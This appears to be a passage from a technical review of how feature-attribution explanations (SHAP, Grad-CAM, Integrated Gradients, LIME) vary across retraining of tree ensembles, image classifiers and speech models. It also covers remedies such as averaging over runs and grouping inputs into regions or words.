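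The Lean proof establishes that the ratio follows from the axioms, but not that real boosted trees satisfy them. At ρ = 0.9, the measured ratio of split counts ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. The importance per split also varied, typically by 35% for trees with one split and 66% for trees six levels deep. The researchers treat the formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

Their main simulation shows how often the order changes when features are interchangeable. It had 20 features in four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group and none between groups. They trained XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, with 50 seeds. Two features from the same group changed order in 48% of seed pairs, close to the 50% expected if the order were random, while two features from different groups did so in under 2%. Each seed also had its own split into training and test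 data, which may have raised both figures but doesn't explain the difference between them.

Explanations varied more for neural networks than for boosted trees on the breast-cancer data. Across 20 small networks, 87% of feature pairs had an unstable order, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Resampling the SHAP background for a single network made only 11% of pairs unstable, so explainer noise was a minor cause.

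The instability also affects explanations of single decisions. One simulation of 10,000 loan applications included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on which of 25 XGBoost models the lender used.

### Averaging over training runs

The researchers' remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), is to train several models independently and average their attributions. It gives up completeness, since two interchangeable features have the same expected average and DASH treats them as tied. An exact tie requires a perfectly balanced set of models, in which each feature of a group came first equally often. In practice the averages differ slightly by chance, so sorting features by them still gives an arbitrary order within the group. The researchers therefore advise reporting a tie when the gap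 between two averages is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

When two features differ slightly in importance, averaging over training runs can find the right order, but it may take many runs. If the true gap is Δ and the gap varies between runs with standard deviation σ, the average of M runs gives the wrong order with probability about Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so it takes about 120 models to reduce this probability to 5%.

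In the experiment on this pair, the flip rate was 45% with single models, 30% with averages of 25 and zero with averages of 50. The last rate had to be zero because the researchers had trained only 50 models, so they had no second average of 50 to compare with the first. Their formula predicts slower progress, with an error rate of about 14% for 50 models.

Caraker and colleagues also tested a fuller version of DASH, which trains 200 XGBoost models with varied settings, discards those that predict poorly, picks up to 30 that rely on different features and averages their SHAP values. The table gives the average rank correlation between repetitions of each method. The simulated data had a within-group correlation of 0.9.

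| Data | Single tuned model | Average over seeds | Full DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

On linear data, changing only the seed works as well as the full method, which suggests that most of the benefit there comes from training the models independently. Caraker and colleagues find a clear advantage for varied models on breast cancer data and on strongly correlated nonlinear data. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models without selecting for variety did even better, scoring 0.976. Single models scored only 0.376, but this overstates the effect of the seed, because each repetition picked the best of 30 settings and could pick a different one.

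Attributions averaged over training runs do not explain any single network, so a hospital that wants to know why its installed network flagged a patient still needs that network's own attributions.

### What masked inputs have to do with it

SHAP, LIME and several other methods hide parts of an input and record how the prediction changes. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a limit on how much such explanations can differ between two models. Let ε be the largest difference between the models' predictions on any masked input. A part's Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between the prediction with that part visible and the prediction with it hidden. Each of these predictions can differ by at most ε between the models, so the part's score can differ by at most 2ε. For an input with d parts, the Euclidean distance between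 the two models' Shapley explanations is therefore at most 2ε√d.

If the models from two runs give the same patch very different scores, their predictions must differ on some masked version of the film. If their predictions match on ordinary films, they must differ on inputs unlike the data, such as an X-ray with a grey square over one lung. In the two-input example, the models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both predict 6 for the input (3, 3). If the method hides x₂ by setting it to zero, the input becomes (3, 0), and the first model predicts 6 while the second predicts 0. Replacing x₂ with its value from a randomly chosen example causes the same problem.

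A method can instead fill in the hidden input with values that are plausible given the visible ones. If x₁ is 3, then x₂ is almost certainly 3 as well, so both models still predict 6 and both receive attributions of (3, 3), assuming that the inputs average zero. With this *conditional* removal, only the models' disagreement on realistic inputs counts towards the bound. When Lin and colleagues tested logistic regression models that differed little on realistic data, conditional removal gave more similar explanations than the other two approaches. However, it requires a distribution that is harder to estimate, and it makes explanations less faithful to the model. For example, the model with weights (2, 0) does not use x₂, yet x₂ receives half of the credit.

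Conditional removal does not make rankings stable either, because two scores that are almost equal in every run can still change order between runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* extends the theorem to conditional SHAP for features with equal causal effects.

The bound is more informative for large units than for small ones. If two models differ by at most 0.01 on all masked inputs, no score can change by more than 0.02. That is a small change for a region with a score of 0.3. But it barely restricts the pixel scores of a film with 50,000 pixels, which add up to at most 1 and so average no more than 0.00002. Pixel scores may still be stable, since the bound is a worst case and Lin and colleagues call it conservative.

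Two models can make nearly identical predictions and still have very different input gradients. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a model changes its predictions by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 1.

### Why the number of inputs is not enough

Adding inputs can make explanations less consistent even if the new inputs contain no useful information. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, trained networks on protein and metabolite measurements from 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza. They added between 100 and 4,000 columns of random numbers to the metabolite data, trained ten networks at each noise level and compared the SHAP rankings of the real features with those obtained without noise. They measured agreement with a weighted version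 of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that here gives more weight to the top of the list. Agreement remained fairly high but fell steadily as they added noise.

The networks under comparison had different inputs, so this drop does not come from seeds alone. Its size also depended on the architecture. When the compared networks had the same layer sizes, agreement fell less if the layers that handled proteins had 512 units instead of 128. When Claborne and colleagues ranked only the metabolites, the ranks varied a good deal between runs, but noise did not seem to affect how much. Some of the metabolites with the best average rank fell to the middle of the list in individual runs, although those runs differed only in their starting weights and in dropout, which switches off random units during training.

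Unlike neighbouring pixels, columns of random numbers are redundant only when the sample is small. With 60 samples, a linear combination of 100 such columns can almost always reproduce any real feature exactly. More samples rule out such coincidences, but they cannot separate true duplicates. The effect of sample size may help to explain a result in *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023), which compared SHAP explanations from near-equal models on five public data sets. The explanations varied a lot with fewer than 128 samples and gradually converged as the sample grew.

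A count of features can also mislead because data sets with more features contain many more pairs. They are therefore more likely to have at least one correlated pair with an unstable order, even if each pair is just as stable. In a survey of 77 data sets for *The Attribution Impossibility*, 35% of those with fewer than 20 features had at least one such pair, compared with 93% of those with 20 to 99 features and 93% of those with more than 100.

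Redundancy causes variation between seeds only when training involves randomness. XGBoost can train each tree on a random sample of rows or columns. When the researchers left this sampling off, 50 different seeds gave identical rankings, even though the features were just as correlated. But the choice between correlated features was still arbitrary. When they fixed the seed and trained each of 50 models on a different 80% of the rows, 45 feature pairs had an unstable order, compared with 67 when only XGBoost's own sampling varied.

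In images, the number of inputs and their redundancy tend to rise together. Scanning a film at twice the resolution produces four times as many pixels, and most of the new ones nearly repeat their neighbours. Different training runs can therefore divide credit among neighbouring pixels in different ways. The division would vary less with four times as many unrelated measurements, provided there were enough patients to estimate the effect of each.

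## Pixel-level and late-layer explanations of images after retraining

Image classifiers have redundant inputs and are trained with randomness, so their pixel-level explanations should vary between runs. Watson and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and Woerl and colleagues on photographs. Woerl and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels, and its maps varied least. Both groups worked mainly with convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, so their results may not apply to newer kinds of network.

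### Digits and chest X-rays

Watson and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For the X-rays, they started from a pretrained DenseNet-121, as CheXNet does, and trained it further to detect edema, using a set of 77,483 images. Between runs they changed the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate, but not the architecture or the data. They explained the predictions with SHAP or Integrated Gradients and then applied their classifier test, in which a consistency of 1 means the runs' explanations were indistinguishable and 0 means they were fully separable.

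| Model | Data | Method | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | SHAP | 0.22 |
| Fully connected network | Digits | SHAP | 0.07 |
| Convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 0.00 |
| Convolutional network | Digits | Integrated Gradients | 0.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 |
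| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | X-rays | SHAP | 0.34 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 |

Consistency depended little on which factor changed. For the convolutional network with SHAP, it was 0.05 when only the data order changed, 0.06 when only the seed changed and 0.09 when only the dropout rate changed. On the X-rays, the SHAP values differed over the lungs and heart as well as in the background. Two common checks of explanation quality, infidelity and sensitivity, correlated only weakly with consistency, so an explanation can do well on them and still change with retraining.

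SHAP explained the support vector machine in the same 784 pixels as the networks, yet its explanations were stable, so raw inputs alone do not cause the variation. Its training problem, unlike theirs, normally has a single solution. The support vector machines did differ between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points in accuracy, but logistic regression identified the right run only 53% of the time. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the stability either. The support vector machines classified 94% of the digits correctly, while GaborNet, a convolutional network with a restricted first layer, managed 95% with a consistency of 0. Watson and colleagues did not try a support vector machine on the X-rays, so this comparison comes only from a fairly easy task.

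The classifier can combine many tiny differences, so the low scores for networks do not show that their maps differed a lot. If pixels were independent and normally distributed, shifting each by 13% of a standard deviation would produce the convolutional network's score of 0.07 on digits. On a 224-by-224 X-ray, a shift of less than 1% of a standard deviation would produce DenseNet-121's score of 0.33. Real pixels are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. The higher score on X-rays does not mean that the explanations were more stable there than on digits.

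Watson and colleagues also calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of values. For four convolutional networks trained on digits, it was between 0.89 and 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. These results are not strong evidence of large differences, because the statistic depends only on the order of the values. If most pixels have scores close to zero, a tiny shift in those scores can push it close to 1.

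### Eight methods on 30 networks

Woerl and colleagues used the signal-to-noise ratio to measure the size of the differences directly. They trained ensembles of 30 networks for each of three architectures (VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101) on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels. The ResNet18 networks all reached validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. The table gives the average ratios on Imagenette.

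| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels.

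If s is the signal-to-noise ratio, the maps of two runs have a cosine similarity of roughly s²/(1 + s²). For ResNet18 this is 0.13 with SHAP, 0.26 with the input gradient, 0.58 with intermediate-layer Grad-CAM and 0.85 with top-layer Grad-CAM. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method which singles out the features a model relies on most may also make the differences between models more visible, so SHAP's low ratio does not make it a bad method.

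In one photograph of a golf ball, the area highlighted by a single network hardly overlapped with the average map. Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand for their variability, so the examples don't show what usually happens. Some classes had higher ratios than others, but the ratio was unrelated to how well the networks predicted the image, so a confident, correct prediction doesn't guarantee a stable map.

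Woerl and colleagues call all of this variation "initialization noise", but much of it doesn't come from the starting weights. When they gave every ResNet18 the same starting weights, the input gradient's ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. If the maps were equally large in both ensembles, fixing the starting weights removed only about an eighth of the variance, and the rest came from random choices during training. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) compares input gradients before and after training and also concludes that random initialization plays little part in the final gradients. The starting weights may still influence which solution training reaches, even if the final map doesn't resemble the initial one.

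The ratio also depended on the architecture. Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks for each of many simple designs, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The ratio grew roughly with the square root of the network's width, as expected if parallel paths average out each other's noise. Deeper networks had lower ratios. Adding nonlinear steps such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, lowered the ratio most. Changing the normalisation method had almost no effect, and the ratio stayed below 1 with a slower, more traditional training procedure.

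Averaging maps over networks removes much of the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging over 30 networks improves it by a factor of about 5.5, and 50 networks by about 7. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, averaging input gradients over about 16 networks, or SHAP maps over about 37, would match the ratio of a single top-layer Grad-CAM map. Averaging three maps improves the ratio by a factor of only 1.7, which may be why Watson and colleagues' ensemble of three DenseNets scored hardly better than a single one.

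Woerl and colleagues also averaged the gradients of 20 networks to generate images that strongly activate a given class. These images often looked cleaner than those from a single network and seemed to show more of the class's typical features. This fits the idea that each training run learns only some of the genuine features. Averaging does not remove errors that all the networks share, such as those caused by their architecture.

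### Are late layers really more stable?

Top-layer Grad-CAM had the highest ratio for every architecture on both data sets. But its maps have no negative values and far fewer cells than input-gradient maps. Both differences can raise the ratio, so the result does not by itself show that higher layers give more stable explanations.

Pure noise gives a ratio of about 0.7 over 30 maps when negative values are set to zero. VGG19's intermediate-layer ratio on Imagenette was close to that, at 0.75, and its top-layer ratio on CIFAR-10 was only 0.82. ResNet18's ratio of 2.36 is much too high to come from noise alone, but some of it could come from patterns that depend little on the particular image, such as highlighting the centre, where photographers tend to place the object. Comparing maps of different images across runs would show how much.

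Coarseness is harder to rule out as a reason for Grad-CAM's advantage. A standard ResNet18 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, so its top-layer map of a 128-by-128 image has 16 cells, each covering 1,024 pixels. A fairer comparison would average the input gradients within the same cells. Under the grouping formula for equal signals, averaging would raise the ratio from 0.59 to 2.36 if the pixels' deviations had a correlation of about 0.06. Input gradients change sign from pixel to pixel, so the real gain would probably be smaller. But without this comparison, it's unclear how much of the advantage comes from the late layer and how much from the large cells.

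Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, show how much the apparent stability of saliency maps depends on the measure. They trained two ResNet50 networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs, then compared the networks' maps by structural similarity and by the intersection over union of their 500 highest-scoring pixels.

| Method | Structural similarity | Overlap of top 500 pixels |
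|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.163 | 0.061 |
| Input gradient, smoothed | 0.227 | 0.122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.085 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.110 |

Grad-CAM scores far higher than the input gradient on structural similarity, but only modestly higher on overlap among the top 500 pixels. The two networks share about 100 of these pixels when explained with Grad-CAM and 57 with the input gradient, compared with about 5 for random choice on a 224-by-224 image. Ye and Farnia attribute Grad-CAM's high structural similarity to its concentrated, block-like patterns. The measure counts two maps as similar where both are nearly flat, and a blocky map has many flat areas.

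Pixel overlap may understate Grad-CAM's stability. For a 224-by-224 image, each cell of ResNet50's top layer covers 1,024 pixels, so the top 500 pixels can all lie around a single peak. If the peak moves to the next cell, the overlap can drop to zero even though a person would say both maps highlight the same object. The true difference in stability probably lies between the two measures. The networks were also trained on different data, so the disagreement is not due to the seed alone.

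Smoothing the input gradient raised its pixel overlap to 0.122, slightly above Grad-CAM's, without moving to a later layer. Ye and Farnia averaged the gradient over 100 copies of the image, with added noise whose standard deviation was 15% of the range of pixel values. But the smoothed map no longer shows the network's gradient at the original image. In their experiments, more noise made the maps of two networks more alike and moved each map further from its unsmoothed version. They also proved an upper bound on the difference between the networks' maps, which falls as noise increases, and one on the difference between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, which rises.

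Coarse maps can also agree for reasons that have little to do with what a network has learned. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) replaced the weights of a ResNet-50 with random values and found that coarse maps stayed structurally more similar to the originals. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, however, Grad-CAM's maps changed when researchers randomised the network, so they do depend on the weights to some extent.

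A late layer need not be the same in every run. A ResNet averages each final feature map over the whole image before classifying, so the prediction depends on how much of a feature is present but not on where it is. In principle, two networks could have the same values in different cells of these maps, make identical predictions and produce different Grad-CAM maps. Watson and colleagues compared the layers of their digit networks and found that the final layers were very similar between runs, but the convolutional layers were not. The final layer produces the prediction, so similar predictions may explain its stability. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which need not be as stable.

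Woerl and colleagues also found that top-layer maps from different runs sometimes differed enough to lead to inconsistent interpretations. They still consider top-layer Grad-CAM the least affected option for users who lack the resources to train many networks.

### Recent experiments and pretrained networks

Apicella and colleagues come closest to a recent repeat of the pixel-level experiments. They used the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. The four methods showed consistent trends, and the comparison between sources of randomness was similar whether they counted the top 5% or the top 25% of features. They did not include Grad-CAM, so their results do not show whether late-layer explanations are more stable.

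Attribution patterns across a whole data set may be more stable than individual attribution maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that individual maps vary between seeds and instead correlates the attribution patterns of different models across image regions. For both ResNet50 and InceptionV3, most of these correlations stayed highly stable when the researchers retrained the models with other seeds. A stable correlation can help detect a shortcut in the data, but it doesn't make any one patient's map reliable.

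Many users now freeze a pretrained network and train only a small new part, the head, on their own data. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) did this with six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, training ten heads for each network. The Grad-CAM maps from different heads had an average correlation of 0.99 for four of the networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. With LIME, the correlations were between 0.76 and 0.88.

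These high figures are weak evidence about retraining a whole network. Grad-CAM used the last convolutional layer of the frozen part, so all ten runs had identical feature maps and could differ only in how they weighted them. The Grad-CAM maps still varied between runs. DenseNet161's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 between runs, but the top 5% of pixels in its Grad-CAM maps had an intersection-over-union of only 0.41. Each run also had its own split of the data, which may account for part of the difference.

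Agreement was much weaker between the six pretrained networks. Their average Grad-CAM maps had low to moderate correlations, and a method that masks small patches of pixels gave correlations near zero for most pairs. A user can therefore get nearly the same map every time from one frozen network but a different map after switching networks. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are weak evidence about the cues people use.

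### Vision transformers

Woerl and colleagues left vision transformers for future work, and nobody seems to have directly repeated their comparison on these models. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. The tokens exchange information over many layers, and in a typical classifier an additional class token collects the information used for the prediction. A popular late-layer explanation, patch decoding, applies the final classification step to each patch token as if it were the class token. This produces a heat map of how strongly each patch suggests a class such as "elephant".

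In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) found that this map can highlight the background instead of the object. In most of the pretrained classifiers they tested, the object's patches scored higher on average than the background in over 90% of images. In DeiT-S/16, a small vision transformer, this was true in only 1.4% of images, although the model classified accurately.

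To test whether the seed could cause this difference, Schaffer and colleagues trained small vision transformers on artificial images, each with an 8-by-8-pixel object hidden in a 20-by-20 field of noise. They tried 147 settings with three seeds each. Most settings favoured one kind of map, but the seed could change which kind appeared. In one setting, the map from one run highlighted the object, the map from another highlighted the background, and the map from the third highlighted neither, although the runs differed only in their seed. Networks trained on the same task performed similarly well.

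They also proved that the training loss cannot prevent such reversals. In a simplified transformer with one attention layer, they constructed a family of weights that depends on a number α. Every member gives the same outputs, which are the best possible for the task. On average, the patch map, a late-layer explanation, highlights the object if α is positive and the background if α is −1 or lower. The contrast between object and background disappears as α grows very large in either direction. Integrated Gradients, a pixel-level method, would give all these networks the same map because it depends only on their outputs.

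The proof concerns a toy model, and the experiments with different seeds used small networks and artificial images, so they do not show how often reversals happen in practice. They also do not test Grad-CAM, which uses gradients. Other evidence suggests that Grad-CAM's stability on convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports an instability score of 17.18 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 0.19 on a convolutional network. On Swin-B, a transformer whose attention works within local windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM. These scores come from a single seed, so they do not measure the effect of retraining.

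Explanation methods that must themselves be trained add another source of variation. *AtomEx* (2026) trained its explainer with three seeds on one fixed vision transformer. Between seeds, the image regions that counted in favour of "beagle" had an intersection-over-union of 0.55, and those for "school bus" 0.75, compared with 0.16 and 0.17 for maps of different images. An experiment that also retrained the transformer would have to separate this variation in the explainer from real differences between the networks.

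## Grouping raw inputs into regions, words and correlated blocks

Grad-CAM's maps may agree between runs partly because their cells are large. Other attribution methods can also use large units if the user groups the raw inputs, for example into regions of a chest X-ray or words in a recording. How much this helps depends on which inputs are grouped together and how each group is scored.

### Two ways to score a group

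A user can compute an attribution for every raw input and then add up the scores within each group. Averaging the scores instead keeps large groups from ranking high just because they are large. Neither method requires running the model again.

The alternative is to *remove the whole group*. The user replaces all of its inputs with neutral values, such as grey pixels or silence, runs the model on the altered input and records how much the prediction changes. LIME and SHAP do this for many combinations of groups, which takes much less computation when there are few groups. Ten regions can be hidden or visible in only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a computer can try them all and calculate exact Shapley values.

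In a linear model, adding up the scores of a group's inputs gives the same result as removing the whole group and measuring how far the prediction falls. For the input (3, 3), the scores of x₁ and x₂ add up to 6 in both the model with weights (2, 0) and the model with weights (0, 2), and removing both inputs lowers either model's prediction by 6.

A group's score can differ from the sum of its inputs' separate scores when the inputs interact. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs, both inputs are 1, and removal sets an input to 0. Removing either input alone changes nothing, so each scores 0 and the sum is 0. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the pair scores 1. If the model multiplies the inputs instead, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the separate scores add up to 2. Removing both also lowers the output by 1, so the pair still scores 1.

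Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values avoid both errors as long as the group does not interact with the rest of the input. If the group does interact, they split the effect of the interaction between the group and the rest. For example, when the output is the group's value times the value of everything else, and both are 1, either method gives the group 0.5, although removing the group lowers the output by 1.

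### Choosing the groups

Comparing explanations across training runs requires the same groups in every run, so the groups should come from the data rather than the network.

The simplest way to group the pixels of an image is to divide it into a grid of squares. Superpixel programs instead form regions that follow the visible edges. One of them, SLIC, describes each pixel by three numbers for its colour and two for its position, then clusters pixels with similar numbers. In medicine, an atlas can supply named anatomical regions once software has aligned each scan with it.

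Speech recordings don't have marked word boundaries as written text does, so Shen and colleagues found them with a forced aligner, a program that matches a transcript to the recording and returns each word's start and end times. They discarded the stretches between words.

For tables, an expert can group related columns, such as all kinds of income, or a program can cluster columns whose correlation exceeds some threshold. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, object that the threshold is subjective and treats correlation as all or nothing. In climate data, distant parts of the ocean can also be strongly correlated, so a sensible group need not be a compact patch on the map.

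### Averaging over image regions

Gong and colleagues average the input gradient within each superpixel and assign that average to all its pixels. They derive this by shifting all the pixels of a superpixel together by a tiny amount and measuring how fast the output changes. For tiny changes, shifting the whole group gives the same result as averaging the scores of its pixels, but the two can differ for large changes, such as blanking out a region.

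In their theory, averaging reduces the squared distance between a trained network's map and the ideal map from unlimited training data by exactly Σ |S| × Var(S). Here |S| is the number of pixels in superpixel S, and Var(S) is the variance of the error within it. Averaging therefore removes errors that vary from pixel to pixel within a superpixel but keeps any error that the whole superpixel shares.

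The theory also covers generalisation, or how much a map's error differs between training images and new ones. Gong and colleagues call an explanation method ε-uniformly stable if changing one training example changes the map of any image by at most ε on average. They prove that this difference in error is then at most ε, and that averaging within groups never raises ε. Averaging can therefore lower the upper limit on the difference, but this doesn't prove that the difference itself shrinks.

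Gong and colleagues measured the structural similarity between the maps of pairs of networks. On CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-18 networks trained on separate parts of the data or from different starting weights, and divided each image into about 100 superpixels of roughly ten pixels each. On ImageNet, they compared two pretrained EfficientNet-B0 networks from different software packages. Pixel-level maps had fairly low similarity for almost all the gradient-based methods, and superpixels raised it considerably on both data sets. The superpixel maps were also more stable than those of three other region-based methods, LIME, Score-CAM and XRAI. Gong and colleagues think this is because their superpixels depend only on the image, whereas the other methods use random or changing masks.

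Some of the improvement may be automatic, since averaging can make even unrelated maps look more alike. This may also explain part of the result of another test, in which superpixels reduced the Euclidean distance between an image's maps from models trained with and without that image.

Their tests of faithfulness are better evidence that superpixels are sensible units. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the predicted probability of the class, so a lower score is better. The insertion test adds the same pixels to a blank image, so a higher score is better. The third measure, μFidelity, is the correlation between the scores of randomly chosen areas and the drop in probability when those areas are masked. The table gives the results for the input gradient on 200 ImageNet photographs, in percent. The number of groups was the same for all three kinds.

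| Unit | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 14.0 | 54.2 | 27.9 |
| Superpixels | 13.8 | 62.9 | 27.2 |
| Square patches | 21.4 | 58.0 | 26.8 |
| Random groups | 23.0 | 42.9 | 24.1 |

Superpixels did about as well as pixels on two measures and better on insertion. Square patches did much worse than superpixels on deletion, so the shape of a group matters as well as its size. With Integrated Gradients, however, superpixels worsened the deletion score from 11.3 to 13.4.

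Gong and colleagues also varied the size of the superpixels. Small ones made the maps of two networks much more similar with little loss of faithfulness, while very large ones reduced both similarity and faithfulness. The best compromise was 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels per photograph. On a 224-by-224 image, each superpixel then covers 25 to 50 pixels, an area far smaller than a lung or a dog's head.

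Photographs have no known correct attribution, so the explanations from two networks could agree and both be wrong. Krell and colleagues therefore generated synthetic maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, using correlations between cells from real observations. The target was the sum of 460 functions, one for each cell, so every cell's true contribution was known. They made nine versions of the data with increasingly strong correlations and varied the training set from 1,000 to a million samples. For each combination, they trained ten fully connected networks that differed only in the seed, 360 in all.

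Stronger correlations did not reduce the average agreement between attributions and the truth, but they made it vary much more. With a million samples, attributions were close to the truth however strong the correlations were. Stronger correlations also had little effect on how faithfully the attributions described the networks, so Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions. On inputs where the networks agreed more with each other, their attributions also tended to be closer to the truth. That is encouraging for researchers who cannot check the truth directly, although this problem contained no shortcut that all the networks could have learned.

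Krell and colleagues then grouped cells into squares of up to 8 by 8 and explained four of the ten networks with SHAP. Even 2 by 2 squares brought the attributions much closer to the truth, and agreement between networks rose in a very similar pattern. Most of the disagreement had therefore been between neighbouring cells, which suggests that the attributions from different runs had favoured different cells carrying nearly the same information.

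In this experiment, Krell and colleagues also scored each square in two ways, first by adding up the SHAP scores of its cells and then by running SHAP again with each square as a single unit. The results were almost identical, which they take as evidence that correlation had not made SHAP itself inaccurate. The design of the problem also favours this result, because cells do not interact in a sum of separate functions, and without interactions both methods should give the same score. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may depend on the form of the function and the type of network.

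### Ranking regions over a whole data set

Averaging over many images can remove further noise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a classifier relies on a shortcut such as a person's sex. Its method, OSCAR, divides every image into the same regions, averages the attributions within each region and ranks the regions. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images.

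OSCAR compares these rankings for three models: the classifier under test, a similar classifier trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict sex. The main result is a partial correlation, which measures how similarly the tested classifier and the sex model rank the regions after removing what the balanced classifier's ranking explains.

In one experiment, the tested classifier learned hair colour from photographs in which almost all the blond people were women and almost all the others were men. The partial correlation was 0.96 or 0.97 for ResNet50 and 0.85 or 0.86 for InceptionV3 across two grid sizes and two sets of superpixels. It remained highly stable when Achara and colleagues retrained all three models with other seeds.

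They credit the regions with smoothing out pixel noise, but the regions probably did little smoothing here. The attributions came from Grad-CAM, which for a standard ResNet50 and a 224-by-224 image has only 49 cells of 1,024 pixels each. The regions were smaller than these cells, averaging between 64 and about 800 pixels. The stability more likely comes from taking the median over 1,000 test images. The coarse map may also be why the choice of regions made so little difference. The method needs images that line up, such as cropped faces or chest films, because otherwise the same region would show different things in different images.

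### Removing whole words

wav2vec2 takes in 16,000 values per second, so a two-second spoken command has 32,000 raw inputs. Shen and colleagues used their nine fine-tuned copies of the model, which form 36 pairs, to test whether larger units make explanations of speech more stable.

The models had three tasks. Two were to identify which of 40 people was speaking and whether the speaker was a man or a woman. The third was intent classification, which means working out the action, object and location in a spoken command. Shen and colleagues explained each prediction in terms of three versions of the input:

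- the raw waveform;
- a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time;
- the embedding, which is the output of the model's frozen early layers.

The explanation methods were the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and feature ablation, which silences one part of the input at a time and records the change in the model's output. On the waveform, LIME and feature ablation worked on 10-millisecond slices because testing every value separately would have taken too much computation.

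Agreement was measured as the overlap between the top 20% of units in two runs, which would be about 0.2 by chance. Without grouping, it was below 0.6 for most combinations of method and input. Even Integrated Gradients, generally the most reliable method, did not exceed 0.5 on most tasks. Agreement for LIME was usually barely above chance, though LIME's random sampling may account for some of the disagreement. The exception was Integrated Gradients applied to the embedding for identifying men and women, where median agreement was about 0.7 but varied widely between pairs of runs.

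Grouping the scores afterwards didn't help. Shen and colleagues summed them within 20-millisecond frames and averaged them within words, but the overall pattern hardly changed. Even on the intent tasks, where words should matter most, agreement did not exceed 0.6. They found this surprising because averaging should smooth out small variations.

Silencing whole words gave much higher agreement on the intent tasks, although less for location than for action and object. Its explanations for the two speaker tasks were not consistently reliable. Both methods score the same words in each command, so the number of units cannot explain why silencing words worked better than averaging over them.

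A likely reason is redundancy within a word. Suppose that "kitchen" lasts 400 milliseconds, or 20 frames. If feature ablation silences one frame, the other 19 are enough to recognise the word, and the prediction barely changes. Each frame's score is then mostly noise, and so is the average of all 20. Silencing the whole word removes the information the model needs to identify the room. Any accurate model's prediction must then change a lot, so the word's score can't vary much between training runs. Shen and colleagues give a similar explanation, and suggest that location scored lower because models can use redundant words to predict it.

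This does not fully explain the poor result for Integrated Gradients, because that method never silences frames one at a time. It evaluates the model on blends of silence and the real input, and training does little to directly constrain the model's behaviour on such blends. Positive and negative scores within a word can also cancel each other out.

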